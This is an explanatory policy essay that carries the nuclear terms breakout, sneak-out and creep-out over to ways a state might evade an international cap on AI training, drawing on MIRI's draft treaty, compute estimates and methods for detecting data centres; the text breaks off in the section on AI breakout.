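# Breakout, sneak-out and creep-out: three ways a state could escape limits on AI

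## The three paths and the AI limits they would escape

Breakout, sneak-out and creep-out are terms from the study of nuclear proliferation for three ways a state can pursue a dangerous technology beyond limits it has accepted. In a breakout, the state openly leaves the agreement and races to build what it forbids. In a sneak-out, the state builds in secret while it stays a member and claims to comply. In a creep-out, it wears the limits down in visible steps, each too small to provoke a strong response. Analysts worked out the distinction for Iran's nuclear programme. It also applies to artificial intelligence, because researchers have begun to draft agreements under which states would cap the development of advanced AI, and a determined government might try to get round such a cap.

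Nuclear analysts have decades of real violations to study, but there is no binding international limit on AI to violate, so arguments about AI have to draw on draft texts, estimates and models.

### The terms in the Iranian case

A uranium bomb needs uranium that is about 90% U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7%, and fuel for a typical power reactor contains 4–5%. The same centrifuges can make both fuel and bomb material, so a country with a fuel industry already owns most of the equipment needed to make bomb material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore visit the plants that a country has declared and check what they produce.

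In *How Close Is Iran to the Bomb?*, Gary Samore (2022) set out three scenarios. In a breakout, Iran makes weapons-grade uranium as fast as it can at its declared plants and tries to avoid detection long enough to delay a foreign reaction. In a sneak out, it makes the uranium at secret plants. In a creep out, it gradually expands enrichment at its declared plants under inspection. Samore thought breakout was too dangerous for Iran and sneak out too likely to fail, because spies and defectors had so often exposed its secret work. He therefore expected Iran to continue its creep out.

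Samore also uses the usual definition of breakout time, which is how long a state would need, once it starts making weapons-grade uranium, to produce enough for a single device, usually put at 25 kilograms. Estimates of breakout time are uncertain, and he likens them to predicting an athlete's time in a race the athlete has never run. They also leave out the months or years of work needed to turn the material into a warhead.

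The vocabulary was looser before this. The Global Security Institute's *DPE*, a glossary from the George W. Bush years, defines "breakout" as any violation, covert or overt, of an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons by an aggressor who then imposes its will on the world as the only nuclear power. The definition includes the aggressor's resulting dominance as well as the violation.

The term "sneak-out" separates the secret route from the open one, a distinction that mattered in the negotiations with Iran. In *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, James Acton (2014) complained that American diplomats were using their leverage on the number of centrifuges, which matters mainly for an open race. By then, the IAEA had found six states in violation of their commitments. All six had hidden activities they should have reported, and none had tried to divert declared material that inspectors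 were monitoring. Acton wanted the United States to give ground on centrifuges and bargain harder for transparency. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face much the same trade-off between cutting capacity and gaining access.

The third word appeared the following summer, a week after Iran and six world powers concluded the 2015 nuclear deal. Gary Gambill's *Nuclear Creepout* (Middle East Forum, 2015) treats "sneakout" as a familiar synonym for covert breakout and adds "what I call nuclear creepout". He uses the term for a mixture of open and covert, legal and illegal activity that cancels out the restrictions without provoking costly reprisals. One of his examples is the deal's cap of 300 kilograms on low-enriched uranium. Iran had to dilute or sell anything above the cap, and Gambill asks what would happen if some 100 kilograms were always stuck in processing or awaiting delivery. He doubts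 that anyone would cancel the deal over it.

Usage still varies. Samore uses "creep out" only for work at declared plants, whereas Gambill includes secret work too. Michael Eisenstadt (2023), in *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy*, uses "breakout" for all three paths and calls the open race "overt breakout". He concedes that this is wider than the traditional meaning, under which a state breaks out when it starts making a bomb. Because that may be too late for anyone to respond, he wants the term to cover earlier and more ambiguous moves as well, such as shifting enriched uranium to a site without inspectors.

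The narrow senses are more useful for AI because the open, secret and gradual routes call for different safeguards. But applying the terms to AI first requires knowing what an AI agreement would limit.

### What an AI agreement would limit

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts those numbers. It usually starts with pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from enormous quantities of text or other data, and continues with post-training, in which developers refine it for particular uses or skills. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. Training and inference use the same kinds of specialised chip, which is a large part of why AI is hard to police.

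The standard measure of a model's training is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip that can perform 989 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format.

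The most detailed proposal for a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers believe that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a treaty, annotated with precedents from arms control. The United States and China would lead the coalition and each hold a veto, while a technical body would run inspections and update the definitions. The text is useful even to readers who don't share MIRI's fears, because almost any serious cap on AI development would need similar parts.

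The draft's main limits are compute thresholds. States may not carry out or permit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. The technical body may grant exceptions for safe specialised uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars. Developers cannot report fewer operations by switching to a lower-precision number format, because the higher of two possible counts applies.

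These ceilings are below the amounts of compute developers already use for training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships, as a precedent for a limit below the current maximum. Existing AI models would remain, however. Developers have released the weights of many of them for anyone to download, and no treaty can recall those copies. To limit further improvement of these models, the draft counts any new training of a pre-agreement model as post-training and forbids post-training above 10²³ FLOP.

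Limits on operations depend on knowing where the chips are. Under the draft, any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Each state has 120 days to submit a register of these clusters, with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and must renew it at least every 90 days. Moving AI chips requires two weeks' notice and the technical body's consent. States may not split a cluster to escape the rule, and chips in separate buildings still count as one cluster if they have a fast enough connection or work on a task together.

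The figure of 16 follows from the thresholds. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed in an 8-bit format, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so one small unregistered cluster would be a slow way to cheat. At the same efficiency, 10,000 of the chips would reach the forbidden 10²⁴ level in little more than a day, which is why large data centres matter so much more than small ones.

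The remaining element is the most contentious, and the drafters say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They propose it because a compute threshold becomes less effective as better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, a trend known as algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three every year. If that rate held, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its makers could then train it without telling anybody. The draft therefore covers research into methods that would greatly raise the capability of general-purpose models or cut the compute they need. It also covers training spread over many sites, and more efficient AI chips and the techniques for making them. The technical body would review some of this work and prohibit the rest. According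 to MIRI, narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation would stay legal.

Physicists know roughly how much weapons-grade uranium makes a bomb, so breakout time has a defined endpoint. The analogy is weaker for AI because nobody can measure an equivalent threshold. The draft ultimately forbids artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no inspector could test for that before it was too late. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would become dangerous. They would rather limit capability directly, but no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they limit compute instead. They set the limits low, call their numbers best guesses, and presume that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without permission is aiming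 at superintelligence.

A state that crosses the line has therefore broken the agreement but has not necessarily gained anything. How much further it would have to go, and how long that would take, are uncertain, unlike the step from 60% to 90% enriched uranium.

### The three paths for AI

With those limits in place, the three paths would look roughly like this.

| Path | What the state does | Does it remain a member? | What others see first |
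|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shuts out the inspectors or announces that it is leaving, then trains above the threshold in data centres that everyone knows about | No, or in name only | The refusal or the announcement |
| Sneak-out | Trains above the threshold, or pursues prohibited research, in secret | Yes, and it claims to comply | Possibly nothing; later, indirect signs such as chips missing from the register |
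| Creep-out | Stretches or passes the limits a little at a time, with an excuse for each step | Yes | Every step, though none that seems worth a crisis |

Some cases are hard to place in the table. Suppose a government runs a forbidden training job inside a declared data centre and tells inspectors that the chips are serving customers. Samore distinguishes breakout from sneak-out by the facility used, so a race at a declared plant is a breakout even if the state tries to hide it for a while. For AI, secrecy is the better test. The government in this example still claims to comply, and the other parties have no open act to respond to, so they face the same problem as in a sneak-out. This problem is realistic because a data centre can switch from permitted to forbidden work without new machinery, and Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access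 to the chips to tell the difference.

Lawful departure is another awkward case. The draft lets a state withdraw with 12 months' notice. According to MIRI, the other members may act during that year to ensure that the leaver does not keep the means to pursue superintelligence, and the leaver must cooperate. A government that followed the procedure would give up the head start that makes a race attractive, so one that wanted the head start would be more likely to skip the notice. It would then face the draft's responses, which begin with trade restrictions and end, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks on its facilities.

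The paths can also follow one another. In Eisenstadt's account, creep-out partly prepares for the other two. The state openly builds up its stock until it needs little more for an open race or a diversion to a secret site. An AI programme could build up chips or better methods in the same way.

MIRI's use of "breakout" does not quite match any of these. In the notes to the draft, it means an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. The notes do not specify whether the attempt is open or secret, so this meaning is closer to the old glossary's than to Samore's.

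### The legal position in November 2026

As of 21 November 2026, no binding international limit on AI training is known to be in force. MIRI's text is a proposal from a research institute, and its drafters acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

Governments and companies have agreed to something much weaker. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed an accord at the White House (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It covers internal controls and outside auditing, but it is voluntary, and because the other signatories are companies, it creates no obligations between states.

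The main development between states came in late September, when the United States and China announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The American name for the talks, reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), uses "super intelligence" as Trump does, to mean AI in general, and not in MIRI's sense. The Chinese statement, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, says "AI".

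On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described what he expected from the talks. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he speaks of exchanging good practice on testing advanced models before release, of keeping human judgement in command and, again, of the incident channel. He does not mention a cap on training.

Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the fuller quotation in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he adds that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. That understanding covers how AI is used, so a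 state could honour it completely and still train a model of any size. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the financial news site BigGo Finance, goes further and reports that the two leaders agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety. The phrase deserves caution until a government publishes a text, and the same report quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi did not go into a definition of superintelligence.

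Trump's speech to the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city makes a treaty look less likely. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that he said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it. Xi, by contrast, called for closer coordination against security risks. The two governments were also still disputing American export controls on advanced AI chips.

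The early steps in the route MIRI sketches towards its agreement are secure channels between officials, disclosures about powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs. Negotiations over verifiable limits follow. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel but have not announced any system of notice for training runs. They are expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

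## What a large AI project needs and what outsiders can see of it

A government training a forbidden model would need chips, electricity, buildings, data and skilled staff. It could also start from the weights and code of an existing model. A large data centre and its power lines show up in satellite photographs, while a model's weights fit on a portable drive. The project's visibility therefore depends a good deal on what the government still has to acquire.

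### How long a training run takes

The duration of a run depends on how much arithmetic it involves and how fast the chips get through it:

training time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. It stays well below 100% because chips spend part of every step waiting for data from memory or other chips.

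A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, would take about 145 days on 100,000 H100s. Each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a 16-bit format, so at 40% utilisation the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second and would finish in 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and other overheads, the project would draw about 140 MW throughout.

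A government willing to wait 290 days could use half as many chips. The run would use the same total electricity, roughly 490 gigawatt-hours, but the site would draw only 70 MW and would be easier to overlook. Lower-precision arithmetic would shorten the run. An H100 is nominally twice as fast in an 8-bit format, which most frontier training runs probably use, according to *Methodology*, Epoch AI's explanation of how it estimates the size of data centres. With all the chips, the example run would then take about 72 days if utilisation held up, which it might not. But the formula covers only the final run, and developers also use compute for experiments and failed attempts.

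Newer chips need less power for the same work. At the start of November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* added about 100,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips to the count for Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that OpenAI uses. These chips accounted for 206 MW and 255,000 H100-equivalents. Each B300 therefore uses about 2 kW before cooling and does the work of about two and a half H100s, which is 0.8 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and other overheads raises this to about 1.0 to 1.1 kW. With B300s, the example needs about 40,000 chips and 100 to 115 MW.

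Chinese chips, by contrast, raise the power needed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW, or 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent before cooling. The same run on that hardware would need more than 200 MW before cooling, so a state without access to the best chips would have to hide a larger power supply.

### Chips

A search for chips can start with the companies that sold them. In January 2026 Epoch AI used financial reports and analysts' estimates to estimate the total number of AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The total exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The 100,000 in the example are less than 0.7% of that. Such an estimate is probably too imprecise to show that so small a share is missing,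 so anyone looking for the chips would need records of individual shipments or serial numbers.

Such records are feasible because so few companies can make advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the fabrication plant instead of relying on finding secret data centres. They expect covert sites to be hard to detect, and they note that better methods for distributed training, in which many sites work on one model, will let a group of small data centres replace a large one. They would locate every chip at a starting date and then monitor it, using inspectors and cameras or hardware that reports its own location. They think inspections could begin immediately, but the reporting hardware would need better protection against tampering.

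A state cannot copy chips the way it can copy files, and building a plant to make advanced ones takes years. But chips are small and valuable, and smugglers can move servers across borders using false papers. A state can also rent time on chips in a foreign data centre. Even when analysts know who owns a data centre, they often do not know who uses it, because cloud companies and AI developers tend to keep their rental contracts secret.

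### Electricity, cooling and buildings

The best public evidence on large sites comes from Epoch AI, whose database covered 99 of them at the end of November 2026. Together they had 15.7 GW of IT power, which is the power available to the computing hardware. The table gives the five largest sites by IT power, with Huawei's for comparison. The last column applies the assumptions from the example above (10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each H100-equivalent and 40% utilisation) to the entire site.

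| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | kW per H100-equivalent | Days for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 0.84 | 10 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 | 18 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 | 14 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 0.88 | 19 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 0.83 | 19 |
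| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 2.10 | 179 |

The times are lower limits, since operators usually divide a site among many jobs and customers, and utilisation may fall as a cluster grows. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity, because Amazon fills it with its own Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt. Power alone is therefore only a rough guide to what a site can train.

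These rankings go out of date quickly. At the beginning of November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. The largest planned site it lists, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. By Epoch AI's count, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024 the largest site was Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The example project would have matched it, but would be only about a fifteenth the size of the largest site now. A project of fixed size becomes less conspicuous as the legal AI industry grows.

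Even so, the example would be a large construction project. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb of about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, it would cost roughly $4 billion, two-thirds of it for hardware. At the upper end, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of the completed Abilene site at $32 billion, on a plot larger than 450 football pitches.

Epoch AI's analysts find sites through news stories, company statements and satellite images. They can tell a modern AI data centre from a warehouse by the cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, the rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. They then count the cooling units and measure their fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so the cooling capacity gives the approximate IT power. To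 convert this into computing capacity, the analysts need to know or guess the type of chip.

The method works fairly well. For one Google building in Omaha, the estimate from fan sizes almost exactly matched the cooling capacity in a permit. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. It also reports that its analysts estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because they mistook one kind of cooling unit for another.

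Satellite images can also show whether a site is running. At Horinger, Epoch AI's analysts saw land clearing in October 2023 and judged the first building operational in June 2025, partly from coloured smears over the cooling fans. Spinning blades leave these smears because a satellite camera records different colours a fraction of a second apart. In March 2026 the analysts saw water vapour above some of the towers, and in May they took parked cars as one sign that a second building had opened. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats such images as independent verification, because public information on these sites is often incomplete.

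Some designs are harder to assess from outside. Amazon cools its New Carlisle halls with outside air and has no external cooling units to count. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) relies instead on finished roofs, generators, regulatory filings and a remark by the head of Amazon's cloud business that about 500,000 chips were running. Observers still had plenty of notice. Workers began clearing the land in February 2024, 16 months before the first seven buildings began operating, which Epoch AI dates to June 2025.

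Outsiders can estimate a site's power much more easily than they can identify its chips. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate for another Huawei site, at Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its power estimate hardly moved, from 199 to 197 MW. The analysts now thought that the buildings held far fewer of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and a large number of Nvidia H20s. If a treaty limited computing capacity, inspectors who relied on pictures of the outside could be wrong by almost a factor of two about a site they had been watching for months.

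Coverage is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimated in early December that its database held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. The database misses a larger share of sites below 100 MW than of larger ones. Many American local governments publish air-quality permits for backup generators online, but practice varies by country, so outsiders know less about sites where the authorities don't publish these permits.

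For smaller projects, electricity use does not narrow the search much. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, puts the draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 MW. It cites an estimate by Pilz and Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed that level. The estimate is probably too low because it misses Chinese and corporate facilities. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospitals also draw power around the clock. A grid operator knows which customers have a load of this size but not what they use it for. A government can also keep the load off the public grid by building its own power plant beside the site, but others could then notice the plant and its fuel supply.

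Heat also can't show what a site's computers are doing. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, from Space.com, describes a thermal image of a 700 MW site at a resolution of 3.5 metres. The image shows where heat escapes and confirms that the site is working. The computers there mine cryptocurrency, but their heat looks the same as heat from chips training a model.

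A power meter at the site can reveal more. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so their electricity use rises and falls with every step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines whether this rhythm is still detectable at the meter for a whole facility. The signal is strong close to the chip. In an earlier experiment, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a fast current probe around a chip's power cables and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, though some methods of disguise defeated it. Detection is harder at the facility meter, and other machinery with a similar cycle can set off a false alarm. An operator can also hide the rhythm, for example by filling the pauses with useless work, so the meter's usefulness depends on how much time and electricity the disguise takes. Getting a meter onto the site requires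 the host government's cooperation or a spy.

Network traffic is a weak signal of training at a single site, because the chips exchange data over cables inside the building. It is a stronger signal if a government divides the work among several sites. The chips must then send each other gradients, the corrections that training makes to the weights, which take up far more capacity than text answers to users. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference as a safeguard by putting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could deliver answers but would have too little capacity for the group to join a larger training run.

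### Data

Of the inputs to pre-training, data is the hardest for outsiders to detect. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), according to DeepSeek's technical report. At about four bytes per token, that is some 60 terabytes of text, which fits on a handful of large hard drives. Images and video take up far more space, but an inspector still could not identify a data centre used for pre-training by its storage.

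Collecting the data is more visible than keeping it. A crawler that downloads web pages leaves entries in the logs of the sites it visits, and a publisher that licenses its archive knows who paid. A government can avoid crawling and licensing by downloading existing public archives of the web, requiring its own companies to hand over the data they hold, or using collections that predate the agreement.

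Post-training needs more specialised material, and developers depend on people for some of it. Labellers write example answers, rank a system's replies and mark its mistakes. Hard subjects such as medicine and programming require experts. This work leaves job advertisements, payment records and many contractors who remember their tasks, although they may not know who the final customer was. A state could assign the work to its own officials or soldiers, who are less likely to talk.

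Developers also use training environments, which are simulated tasks with an automatic check on the result. In a simple one, the model tries to fix a bug in a computer program, a test checks whether the fix works, and training reinforces whatever led to success. A company that sells such environments has a record of the sale, but a government that has bought the software or written its own can run any number of copies without telling anyone.

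A developer can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. If the stronger model runs on its maker's computers, the maker can see which accounts are asking questions and how many they ask, so a very large campaign stands out unless the developer spreads it over many accounts. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think DeepSeek "almost certainly" trained on the outputs of Western models despite prohibitions, but they give no source for this. If the stronger model's weights are public, the developer can run the model on its own computers, where the maker can't see the questions.

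Synthetic data, which a model generates for use in training, makes all of this harder to see. Most of the traces above exist because the developer dealt with somebody else, such as a website, a publisher, a contractor or a rival. If a developer generates its own examples and uses a second model to grade them, no outside party is involved who might notice. Generating the data is a form of inference, so it still uses compute, but it looks much like serving ordinary customers. Inspectors who hoped to detect a project through its data would have to go back to monitoring chips. Synthetic data is a limited substitute, because a model can pick up errors from poor examples, and some skills still need human judgement or real-world measurements.

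### Skilled staff

DeepSeek's report on V3 lists about 200 contributors, including a group credited with data annotation. The final training run for that model used less than a hundredth of the compute in the example above, so the number is not a reliable guide to staffing a larger project. But it does suggest that the people who design and train a model could fit in one office building. Many more people would build and maintain the data centre, and most of them would not need to know what it was for.

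Experts usually publish papers and speak at conferences before they join a secret project, so their sudden silence can reveal the project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. The same clue would be less reliable in AI, where companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons.

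People can also report what they know. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely separate ways to check compliance, three of which depend on staff: protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with personnel, and national intelligence work. They consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, unlike most of the technical methods, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A government that keeps the group small lowers the risk of exposure but probably slows the project.

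Researchers can move to another city or country with little equipment, but an experienced researcher can't be copied like a file. However, Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that language models may soon replace some of the skilled staff a nuclear weapons programme needs. If the same happened in AI research, a secret project would need fewer recruits, which would leave fewer people able to expose it.

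### Weights, code and the comparison with uranium

A government that starts from an existing model can skip most of the work described so far. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 0.7 terabytes at one byte each, and the code that runs it is far smaller. Anyone can lawfully download the weights of an open model. Stealing the weights of a closed model may set off an alarm as the file leaves the company's network, which is why Scher and Thiergart strongly emphasise security at the data centre. After that, the thief can make as many copies as it likes, and a copy uses no power until someone runs it.

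Weapons inspectors have a similar problem with the later stages of building a bomb. Allison and Herzog explain that enriching uranium and separating plutonium produce detectable emissions or require large plants, whereas a state can assemble the weapon itself in a small laboratory. Inspectors have therefore concentrated on the production of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. In AI, the large data centre is the visible part, so it is the natural place to inspect. A state can research better methods or further train an existing model with far fewer chips.

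Unlike enriched uranium, an AI model's weights can be copied. Inspectors can weigh the uranium that enters and leaves a plant, and if some is missing, they know it may have gone elsewhere. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing for inspectors to notice. New methods are even harder to track, since one researcher can explain them to another in conversation.

Copying also makes violations harder to reverse. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran could sell its surplus enriched uranium abroad and would then no longer have it. A state that surrendered an illegal model could keep a copy, and the other parties would have no way to prove that it hadn't. Chips are more like centrifuges than uranium because they are durable, countable and reusable. Unlike with a model, a state that surrenders its chips no longer has them.

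### Can a treaty count and cap AI?

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy in July 2026, reject the idea. They argue that arms control depends on counting weapons and capping their number, while AI is a general-purpose capability that serves the whole economy. The same model, they write, can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find no change in the inventory. States compete over chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and they say none of these can be inspected or capped.

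According to an end note, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, and the ideas came from one author's conversation with it. Dodge and Hochberg then edited the text. Claude's role is a reason to check the section's factual claims against other sources, though it doesn't make the argument itself weaker.

The argument is correct that a treaty could not use counting to enforce a distinction between permitted and forbidden uses of a general-purpose model. Its claim about chip time is much weaker, because chips are physical objects and each has a maximum speed. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ useful operations in a year, whatever their owner uses them for. Anyone who knows the number of chips can therefore calculate a ceiling on the training they can support. Baker and colleagues build on this with "compute accounting", in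 which the operator declares its jobs and inspectors check whether the declared work adds up to what the chips could have done. An unexplained gap between the two would be a warning sign.

Harack, Trager and colleagues make the general case for this approach in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They argue that compute is easier to place under verifiable controls than data or algorithms because it is physical. They think states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, even if developers learned to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency. They also think states can learn only the broad outlines of one another's activity from outside, such as investment in chips and power. Inspectors need the host's cooperation to check what the chips are computing.

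That requirement brings back Dodge and Hochberg's political argument that China would sign an agreement and cheat, while the United States, bound by its own laws, would comply. Their historical evidence only partly supports the view that verification is impossible. By their account, the other powers knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act. That was a failure of enforcement rather than of verification, so better counting would not have helped.

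Their preferred policy also relies on hardware. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them, and they call hardware the most visible of the available chokepoints. As evidence that the present controls leak badly, they cite three men whom Singapore charged with fraud in 2025 over the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. Such evasion would be as much a problem for a treaty as it is for export controls. But an exporter that can trace its chips well enough to deny them to a rival has much of what a treaty would need to count them. The remaining disagreement is mainly over whether rivals would admit each other's inspectors and act on what the inspectors found.

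Counting chips does not limit algorithmic progress, so MIRI's draft also restricts research. The objection that inspectors have nothing to count is much harder to answer for research than for chips.

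## Breakout: leaving openly and racing

A state that leaves an agreement openly gives up secrecy and relies on speed. Under the technical definition in *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* (Henderson, 2021), a breakout succeeds when a state presents the world with a nuclear capability that neither diplomacy nor force had time to prevent. Analysts can estimate how long an Iranian breakout would take. For AI, they can calculate the length of a training run but know much less about the stages before and after it.

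### How long a nuclear breakout takes

According to Samore, breakout time depends mainly on the centrifuges' combined power and how enriched the starting material is. Doubling the number of centrifuges roughly halves the time. The starting material matters so much because most of the work comes at the beginning, when a plant has to process a great deal of natural uranium to concentrate the little U-235 it contains. Raising natural uranium to 4.5% takes about three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%, and raising it to 20% takes about nine-tenths. A plant that needs 12 months to make a bomb's worth from natural uranium would therefore need about three months from 4.5% material and about five weeks from 20% material.

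Higher enrichment also reduces the amount of material needed. To make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, Iran would need about 5,000 kg of natural uranium, 1,000 kg of low-enriched uranium, 200 kg enriched to 20%, or 60 kg enriched to 60%. These weights are for uranium hexafluoride (UF6), the gas that centrifuges spin.

Before the 2015 deal, Iran's breakout time was one to two months. The deal lengthened it to about a year by limiting centrifuges and enriched uranium. Iran cut its first-generation centrifuges from roughly 18,000 to 5,000 and gave up all its 20% uranium. It also reduced its low-enriched stock from about 7,000 kg to 300 kg, less than a third of what one bomb requires. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran gradually rebuilt its capacity. By 2022 Samore put the breakout time at a few weeks if Iran started with its 60% uranium. A second bomb would probably have taken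 a few months, because Iran would have had to start from 20% uranium. Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants in June 2025, so these figures no longer describe Iran's position.

After a few weeks of enrichment, Iran would still have had to turn the enriched uranium gas into metal, shape the metal and assemble a warhead. In October 2020 an Israeli military intelligence officer estimated that this could take as long as two years, or less than a year for a test device. Samore calls this period a "window of vulnerability", in which other powers know what Iran is doing but Iran has no bomb yet to deter an attack. Iran could shorten the window by making the non-nuclear parts beforehand, but foreign intelligence might notice. Cutting breakout time from a year to a few weeks helps the violator less than it seems to, because the months of warhead work remain.

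### Leaving, switching the chips and restarting research

No state has attempted an AI breakout, but its likely stages can be inferred from how developers build models and what the draft agreements would make them stop doing.

A government would probably begin by expelling the inspectors instead of giving 12 months' notice. If inspectors were continuously present at the chips, as Scher and colleagues propose, the other parties would learn of the expulsion almost immediately, so the government would want everything else ready by then. A small group could prepare the code and data in advance, much as Iran could have prepared the non-nuclear parts of a warhead. If the agreement had also required locks that stopped the chips unless a rival regularly gave permission, engineers would have to defeat the locks before the race could start.

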